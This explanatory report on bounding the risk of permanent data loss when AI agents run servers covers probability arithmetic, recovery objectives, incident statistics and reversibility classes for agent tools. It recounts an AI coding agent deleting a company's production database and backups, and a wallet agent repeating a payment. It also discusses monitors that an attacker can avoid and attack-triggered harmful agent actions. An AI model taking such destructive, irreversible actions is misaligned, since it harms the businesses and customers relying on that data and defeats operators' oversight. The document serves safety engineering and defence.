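OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The data was later recovered, as Crane announced on 27 April, three days after the deletion (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

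In both cases one command deleted the live data and the backups the customer was counting on, and a copy held by the hosting company saved the data. Neither customer could have confidently included that copy in a model. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume through the same interface. In the support thread *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

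The PocketOS case also involved a missing transition. Abdelwahab explains in the Railway blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a person who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion sent by a program took effect immediately. An engineer who knew only the dashboard would reasonably have modelled deletion as reversible.

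The arithmetic of shared causes is simple. Suppose an agent's mistake destroys the live data with probability 0.001 in a year, and the backup is unusable 1% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the chance of losing everything is 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵. If one mistake in ten deletes the backup as well, it is

0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴,

which is eleven times higher. A second backup that the same command can delete lowers this only to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. Moving the first backup to an account that the agent's credentials can't reach brings it back to 10⁻⁵, provided the two accounts share no other weakness.

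Rehearsals don't reveal faults that also remove the backup, because a rehearsal of Restore starts with an intact backup. If a fifth of real faults removed the backup, always choosing Restore would bring the server back with probability 0.8 × 0.989, or about 0.79, even if the rehearsals had measured every rate correctly. Accounting for such faults requires splitting Degraded into two states, one with a backup and one without.

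Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and runs every destructive command by hand. Each night a program also restores the latest backup into a fresh database and runs a query on it, so he would discover a missing backup within a day instead of during an outage. Railway changed its interface so that programs' deletions also wait 48 hours, and it delays the deletion of backups too. In a model, the delay replaces a transition to Lost with a transition to a new state from which the staff can recover for 48 hours, if somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, staff who return at 9 a.m. on Monday are 15 hours late.

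### Doubt about the proof itself

The unlisted transition in Rebuild made a proved probability of 1 false without any mistake in the proof. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a way to account for errors like this when the calculated risk is very small. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument about its probability is sound. A risk report gives only the probability of X assuming A. The probability that matters is

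P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose a proof puts the risk of permanent loss at 10⁻⁶, there is a 1% chance that the model behind it is wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁶ × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴.

The total risk is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the proved risk of 10⁻⁶, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the model. Lowering the proved risk to 10⁻⁹ would reduce the total by about 1%, whereas halving the doubt would reduce it by about half.

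A 1% chance that the model is wrong is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones do, and retractions catch only conspicuous errors. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of administrations, even though the sums are simple and they try hard to get them right. The risk if the model is wrong is harder to estimate, and reasonable estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more. A rough guess is still better than leaving this risk out, which treats it as zero.

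An error in the model could mean that the true risk is higher or lower than calculated. When the calculated risk is 30%, either is plausible. When it is one in a million, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher, so allowing for almost any error raises the estimate. This correction hardly matters for a bound like "back within 24 hours with probability 0.95", where it would change the third decimal place at most. It matters for lifetime bounds on permanent loss, which use much smaller probabilities.

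Another objection is that the doubt never goes away, since a new argument can be flawed too. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument still reduces it. If two independent proofs each have a 1% chance of being unsound, both are unsound with probability 10⁻⁴, and the total in the example falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Two teams that check the same three-state model with different software reduce the doubt much less, because a transition missing from the model is missing for both.

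Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, model and calculation to locate possible errors. For the server, the theory is that a Markov decision process can describe outages, the model is the table, and the calculation is the verifier's work. Suppose the chances that these are adequate are 0.999, 0.99 and 0.999, respectively. The chance of a flaw somewhere is then about 1.2%, and a perfect proof checker would lower it only to 1.1%. Computer-checked proofs nearly eliminate calculation errors, but those errors account for little of the risk in this example.

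### Can verification cover an open world?

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI point out that a proof is about symbols, which may not match the physical world. Engineers can prove that the software of a Mars lander has no internal bugs, but the proof is no evidence that the parachute will open. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to people would require a model of the human body, and proving that a chatbot's answer will mislead nobody would require a model of its readers. Both proofs would also need data on the present condition of the people involved, and nobody is close to having such models or data. There is also no simple way to confirm that a physical machine is the one the proof describes. The critics expect useful estimates about simplified models over short periods, but no strong guarantees about powerful AI in the physical world.

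Defenders answer that their proposal is narrower. Proving that a DNA synthesiser refuses a fixed list of pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. Likewise, a bound on recovering one server requires a model of its disks, backups, credentials and installer, not the whole world. A narrower claim makes the model easier to complete, but it can still omit something important. Both incidents involved small systems like this, and in each, a fact about the tools that nobody had taken into account turned a routine job into an apparent total loss.

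*Overapproximation* means giving the model more possible behaviours than the real system has, so that a bound proved for the model also holds for the system. The original thesis of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme called for models that combine ordinary probabilities with unknowns that have no probability, and its verification methods included a search for the worst way to resolve those unknowns. For the server, the modeller could add an outcome called "anything else" to each attempt at Rebuild, with a probability of up to 0.001, and count it as Lost. In the worst case, the full 0.001 comes out of the chance of success, so the guaranteed probability of return is 0.499 / 0.5, or 0.998. This bound holds for any unmodelled events during a repair, as long as their total probability is at most 0.001 per attempt.

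An allowance small enough to be useful is hard to justify. Under always Rebuild, keeping the yearly risk within 1% requires surprises to occur in no more than about one attempt in 73,000, and nobody can establish that by rehearsal. An allowance of 1 is always justified, but it reduces the guaranteed probability of return to 0. Overapproximation therefore makes the doubt that Ord and colleagues describe an explicit part of the model, but somebody still has to choose the allowance.

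The second reply is to check, while the system runs, that observations still fit the model. Ammann includes such monitoring among the programme's current aims, as an extra layer of defence that should alert people to anomalies as they emerge. The original thesis singled out for monitoring the claims that a safety proof relies on. Grigorev's nightly test is a check of this kind, since any bound that uses Restore assumes a working backup.

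A monitor can also test probabilities. Suppose it starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies the stake by 1.8 after each failed Rebuild and by 0.2 after each success. If the success rate really is 0.5, this is a fair game, so by the result behind confidence sequences the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the installer breaks, the stake passes 100 after eight failures in a row, which take 32 hours, and the staff know they can no longer rely on the bound.

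Monitoring works when an assumption fails visibly some time before the system relies on it. It is nearly useless against the 0.001 chance of loss that the model omits, because the first observation that conflicts with the model is the loss itself. It is also weak against an attacker who knows what the monitor checks and avoids disturbing those things until the attack.

The third reply is to let guarantees expire. The original thesis aimed for guarantees over a finite horizon. An operator might prove that the next hundred changes are safe, let the agent make them, and require a fresh proof before the next hundred. This limit keeps a small error in the model from growing into certain loss over the changes that any one proof covers. In Rebuild, the unlisted transition gives a day's hundred changes a risk of 0.2%.

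But over a year of daily renewals the risk is still 52%. Expiry helps when the operator learns something between periods. Before each renewal, the staff could confirm that a backup exists which the agent can't delete, that the agent's credentials have no new permissions, and that the hosting company's interface still works as documented. Checking for such a backup before the agents started work would have caught the weakness at PocketOS.

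The system also needs a safe state to wait in when a guarantee runs out. The server's agent can stop making changes while the server is Normal, but an aircraft in flight can't stop, so its guarantee has to last until it lands, or at least until the backup policy can land it.

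## Choosing the numbers and testing them

An operator who requires the server to be back within 24 hours with probability 0.95 should be able to explain why they chose those figures rather than two hours and 0.999. Engineers who run factories, computer networks and payment systems have had to justify similar figures for decades, and much of what they learned applies to recoverability bounds.

### Availability and what it leaves out

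*Mean time between failures* (MTBF) is the average running time from the end of one outage to the start of the next. Some engineers measure from one failure to the next instead, which adds the repair. *Mean time to repair* (MTTR) is the average length of an outage. *Availability* is the share of time for which the machine works:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR).

A machine with one 8-hour outage per 1,000 hours of running has an availability of 1,000 / 1,008, or 99.2%. One 80-hour outage per 10,000 hours gives the same availability, so availability can't replace a recovery deadline.

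The formula also assumes that every outage ends. Suppose the AI agent makes one change an hour, so the server runs for 100 hours on average before it degrades. Under always Rebuild, its availability is 100 / 108, or 92.6%. Under always Restore, successful repairs average 1.1 hours, which gives 98.9%. But under always Restore, one fault in 91 ends in Lost, so the server lasts about 9,200 hours on average, or just over a year. There is a 79% chance that nothing goes permanently wrong in the first three months, and in that case a report on those months would make Restore look clearly better.

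If permanent losses occur at a constant rate λ, the probability that the machine still exists at time t is e^(−λt), and its availability can't be higher than that. With an average of one loss per 10,000 hours, this upper bound is 42% after a year and 1.3% after five years. For any λ above zero, it approaches zero over time. The availability formula can still give 99% because its average repair time is calculated only from completed repairs.

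### Limits on lost time and lost data

Contingency planners set limits on single outages. Swanson, Bowen and colleagues (2010), in *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, define three of them for US government agencies:

- The *maximum tolerable downtime* is the longest interruption of a business process that its owner is willing to accept, considering all the consequences.
- The *recovery time objective* is the longest that one resource, such as a server, can be unavailable before the effect on other resources and on the business process becomes unacceptable.
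- The *recovery point objective* is the moment before the outage to which staff need to be able to recover the data. It depends on how much lost data the process can tolerate.

The recovery time objective is normally shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because people have to catch up on work after the server returns. If a shop can manage for 36 hours without processing orders and needs 12 hours to re-enter them, the server has to be back within 24.

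The server's three states don't record the age of its data, so none of its bounds limits how much data a recovery may lose. Suppose backups run once a day and faults occur at random times. Even if Restore always worked, only one recovery in six would restore data at most four hours old. Meeting a four-hour recovery point objective with probability 0.95 would require a backup about every 4.2 hours. The modeler can express this by splitting Normal into a state with recent data and a state with old data, and putting only the first in the safe set.

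None of the three definitions includes a probability. A 24-hour recovery time objective could mean that the average recovery takes at most 24 hours, that 95% of recoveries meet the deadline, or that all of them do. Under the always-Rebuild policy, only the first two are true, so using such an objective as a recoverability bound requires adding a probability.

NIST, the US standards institute that publishes the guide, recommends asking the people who depend on the system how many hours of disruption are acceptable. In its made-up example, invoicing can stop for up to 72 hours because a longer outage would affect more than 1,000 staff. A report can be at most 30 hours late because after that the news media would raise concerns.

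Staff then compare costs. Downtime costs more the longer an outage lasts, while the recovery system costs less if it is allowed to be slower. The operator should choose the recovery time with the lowest total cost, which isn't always where the two curves cross, although the guide treats that point as the best choice. Suppose downtime costs €750 an hour and a system that can recover in t hours works out at €10,000 − €500t per outage. The curves cross at 8 hours, where the total is €12,000, but immediate recovery would cost only €10,000. The number of outages matters too, since a standby machine costs the same each year whether or not anyone needs it.

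### Limits set by regulators

Operators whose outages harm other people often can't choose their own limits. According to NIST's guide, any system that supports a US agency's essential functions must have a maximum tolerable downtime of 12 hours or less. The agency must also be able to continue those functions from another site for up to 30 days. These limits work like α and β in the signal temporal logic formula for recovery and durability, with α at 12 hours and β at 30 days.

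Financial regulators are stricter. The *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* (2012) are international standards that national authorities put into effect for payment systems, clearing houses and similar institutions. They come from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, and a committee of central banks now called CPMI. Under the principles, an institution's critical computer systems should be able to resume within two hours of a disruption, and the institution should be able to complete settlement by the end of the day, even in extreme circumstances. A bank that doesn't receive money due that day may be unable to make its own payments, so a long outage at one institution can disrupt many others.

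The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, directly binds banks, insurers and many other financial firms. Each firm sets its own recovery time and recovery point objectives for each of its functions, and must consider how critical the function is and how its failure would affect the market.

A short deadline can encourage a dangerous repair. For the server, only Restore can meet the two-hour deadline, and each use carries a 1% risk of permanent loss. CPMI and IOSCO faced the same problem with cyberattacks. In their 2016 guidance, they kept the two-hour target but told operators to use judgement about when to resume, because a system that restarts while an attacker still controls part of it can spread the damage.

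Both the EU act and NIST's sample policy call for testing recovery plans at least once a year. Annual tests are enough to reveal a plan that doesn't work at all, but they are weak evidence of how likely a plan is to succeed. Ten successful tests show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of success is at least 0.74. Showing that it is at least 0.95, with the same confidence, would take 59 years of annual tests without a failure.

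### What records of real outages show

Past outages may not be a better source of figures than a yearly test, because their average length can be misleading. Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, described patterns in almost 10,000 public reports of software failures from the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID). In company after company, most incidents are short and a few are very long, so the average depends heavily on the few. One company's average looked very bad in one quarter because a log update that worried nobody took 116 hours. People also disagree about when an incident began and ended.

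In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič tested whether average incident duration can show that recovery has improved. He split real incidents from three companies into two groups, shortened the incidents in one group, compared the averages, and repeated this many times. The abstract calls such statistics "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis". Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results, and Nash's *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022) gives the number of incidents each company had in 2019.

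| Company | Incidents in 2019 | Simulations in which the average got worse | Simulations with a gain of 15 minutes or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 173 | 38% | 49% |
| B | 103 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 609 | 20% | 64% |

Nash repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, and the average moved in the wrong direction about a third of the time, even though the improvement was real in every simulation. *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* describes a later version in which Nash shortened every incident in one group by 10%. Only a company with thousands of incidents came close to detecting the change reliably, and even there the comparison was sometimes wrong.

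Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) goes further and concludes that trends in average repair time convey no useful information. The author drew simulated repair times from a very heavy-tailed distribution with a true mean of 15 minutes, then averaged them in groups of 25. The averages seemed to show a good start, a setback, months of steady improvement and a collapse in month 12, although the distribution never changed.

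How much this matters depends on how heavy the tail is. If the chance that an outage lasts longer than t falls in proportion to t^(−s), with s between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. Halving the error in an estimated mean then takes 2^(s/(s−1)) times as many outages, compared with four times for data with finite variance. *Typical models of the distribution system restoration process* (2026) reports values of s between 1.6 and 1.9 for real power cuts across several utilities. These give a factor between 4.3 and 6.3, so the mean is slow to estimate but not worthless. The blog's invented data have an s of about 1.04, which gives a factor of about 24 million.

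A deadline bound is easier to test than a bound on the tail mean, because each recovery either met the deadline or didn't. If 5 of 100 independent recoveries were late, the estimated share of late recoveries is 5%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, whether the late ones took 25 hours or 25 days. An estimate of the tail mean, however, depends on how long the late recoveries took.

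The spread of repair times matters even to an operator who cares only about delays. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a design study of repairs in space, applies a standard result about queues, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. Suppose one engineer repairs servers in the order they fail, and faults arrive at random. The average wait before a repair starts is

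ρ · m · (1 + c²) / (2(1 − ρ)),

where m is the mean repair time, ρ is the share of time the engineer is busy, and c² is the variance of the repair time divided by m². The three repairs below all average 8 hours, and the engineer is busy half the time.

| Repair | c² | Average wait before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Always Rebuild | 0.5 | 6 hours |
| Exponential | 1 | 8 hours |
| 2 hours in nine cases out of ten, otherwise 62 | 5.1 | 24 hours |

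A few very long repairs quadruple the wait for everyone else, so a deadline that starts at the fault should include queueing time as well as repair time.

Whether the industry appears to have improved also depends on the choice of statistic. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) compares user and operator reports on web, cloud and gaming services with an older archive of computer failures. The median outage was no shorter than 20 years earlier, and for web services it was about five times longer according to operators' reports. The 95th percentile of outage length, however, was 4 to 10 times shorter. The comparison is rough because the older archive mostly covers hardware, but a target based on the median would not have reflected the large improvement in the longest outages.

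Users and operators also see outages differently. When GitHub failed on 13 July 2020, the company began investigating at 4:06 a.m. UTC, but users reported nothing until the European morning. Across the services Talluri and colleagues studied, users reported shorter and more frequent failures than operators did. In user reports, longer failures were somewhat more severe, with a correlation of 0.3. Nash found essentially no link between length and severity in about 7,000 incidents from companies' status pages. Both results may be right, since operators grade severity by their own criteria. An owner who wants to limit harm to customers should therefore measure that harm directly instead of inferring it from the length of an outage.

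Figures from ordinary cloud services may not suit AI systems either. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that mitigation times for incidents at Microsoft differed markedly between services built on large language models and other cloud services.

Nash would replace average repair time with close study of individual incidents, including near misses and the number of people and teams each one required. This is good advice for understanding failures, but an operator still needs a number to decide whether the agent may keep running. Near misses are far more common than permanent losses, so staff can get part of that number by counting how often the agent came within one step of a loss.

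### How AI developers have begun to classify recovery

Most software tools that AI agents use come with no recovery figures. Waghmare and Sufi's five classes are a simpler starting point, and their registry gives each tool a draft label.

| Class | What recovery would involve | Suggested permission | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent has changed | Act alone | 333 |
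| R1, restorable | The agent can write back a full record of the earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone | 115 |

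If the labels are right, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything can do something irreversible. Many developers rely on hints attached to each tool, such as "read-only" or "destructive", but these hints can't express R2. Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes for 481 tools, and 118 of the classes differed from the registry's labels.

They also tested whether some of the documented undo operations work. In Git, which stores versions of files, the command that undoes a commit restored everything they measured in ordinary cases, but if the agent had committed in the middle of merging two versions, the record of the merge was gone. In the database program SQLite, deleting a newly created table sometimes left a small internal table behind. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari, and none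 of the three recovered text from an unsaved rich-text editor.

Restoring the agent's saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later edits, but two safer methods preserved them. The first undid the agent's edit only if the file had not changed since, so it left the agent's mistake in place. The second merged the versions, which removed the mistake and kept the colleague's work if the two edits were in different paragraphs, but left the file alone if they were on the same line.

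To see how the classes would affect permissions, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs by AI agents. A rule that also tracked what the agent had read would have stopped it for approval before all 29 harmful actions they could trace to an attack, compared with 18 for a rule that asks before every write. It added only nine requests in 1,209 harmless runs. All the extra cases came from treating any visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the result depends on that choice. The replay also can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal.

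The classes contain no probabilities or deadlines, and each describes a call that succeeds as requested, so the 1% chance that Restore destroys the server would not affect Restore's class. An operator can use the classes to find actions that need a recovery bound, mainly those in R1 to R3, but then has to measure how often the recovery works and how long it takes.

### Assumptions that don't carry over

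Mean time to repair came from production lines, where the same parts wear out in the same ways and workers replace them with identical ones. Those conditions justify three assumptions that are doubtful for a server run by an AI agent.

Failures may not be independent. Suppose two servers, each with 99.2% availability, can stand in for each other. If they fail independently, both are down for about half an hour a year. If a tenth of each server's outages hit both at once, both are down for over seven hours a year. Talluri and colleagues found that configuration errors caused most of the outages that Microsoft and Google explained, and were the main cause of those affecting several regions, since one wrong setting can reach many machines. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news* listed nine large incidents, affecting Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple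 and Anthropic, among others. According to press reports, none was an attack, and some reports linked the outages to work on fixing security vulnerabilities. Running copies of one AI agent on every server adds another common cause, because the copies are likely to make the same mistake.

There may be no good earlier state to restore. If an agent's error goes unnoticed for ten days and the company keeps backups for seven, every backup contains the error. On a public ledger, such as the one behind a cryptocurrency, a completed payment cannot be undone. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) describes a wallet agent that received a false report of failure, retried, and made a $200 exchange twice. Retrying is harmless for Rebuild only because the staff can see whether the last attempt worked. Yin aims to guarantee that each request has either no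 effect or exactly the effect the user approved, exactly once. This moves the bound from recovery back to avoidance, which is appropriate when nothing can be undone.

The people may not know the system. In a 2019 case that Nash retells in her slides, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, restarted a test database server and found that it could no longer connect because a security certificate had expired. After asking everyone on the team, the engineers learned that the key for renewing it was lost. The live service kept running only because its connections had never dropped, and its machines would have refused new ones after any interruption. The service would have looked Normal on every dashboard, but its probability of recovering from a restart was much lower than anyone believed. Staff who have left the server to an AI agent for a year probably know less about it than GitLab's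 engineers knew about theirs.

### Setting a number and testing it

An operator can combine these methods as follows. The figures are for the server, with one change an hour and staff who always choose Rebuild.

1. *Start from the harm.* The shop can stand 36 hours without processing orders and needs 12 to catch up, so the deadline is 24 hours from the fault.
2. *Turn the harm into a probability.* The server has about 81 faults a year. If the owner can accept one missed deadline a year, the probability of meeting each must be at least 1 − 1/81, or 0.988. Rebuild's 0.984 is too low. The owner can have the agent make fewer changes, or accept two missed deadlines, which lowers the threshold to 0.975.
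3. *Limit permanent loss separately.* A limit of 1% a year leaves about 0.012% for each fault, so routine use of Restore is out of the question.
4. *Define success before testing.* The definition should say when the clock starts, who does the repair, what they may use, how old the data may be, and whether a fresh backup has to exist at the end. Some rehearsals should start without a backup, without warning, and with staff who have only the written instructions. Showing 0.975 at 95% confidence takes about 120 rehearsals in a row without a miss.
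5. *Record every attempt, including the ones that people gave up on.* The orbital repair study warns that routine successes fill the records while the worst cases disappear when someone throws the equipment away. Suppose staff abandon any Rebuild that hasn't worked after 12 hours. The completed recoveries average 6.3 hours, well below the true 8, and all of them finished on time. Statisticians call the abandoned cases *censored*, because their full length is unknown. If every attempt has the same chance of success, dividing all the hours worked, including those on abandoned cases, by the number of successes gives the correct 8. If staff give up on the hardest faults first, that figure is still too low, and the operator should count abandoned cases as missed deadlines.
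6. *Revise the model after every real outage and every change of agent.* Yin's safeguards raised the pass rate on a set of 60 adversarial tests by about 74 percentage points with two language models and by about 3 with a more cautious one, so results from one model may say little about the next. New data should change the estimated probabilities. The threshold should change only if the tolerable harm has changed, because an operator who lowers it whenever the server misses it no longer has a bound.
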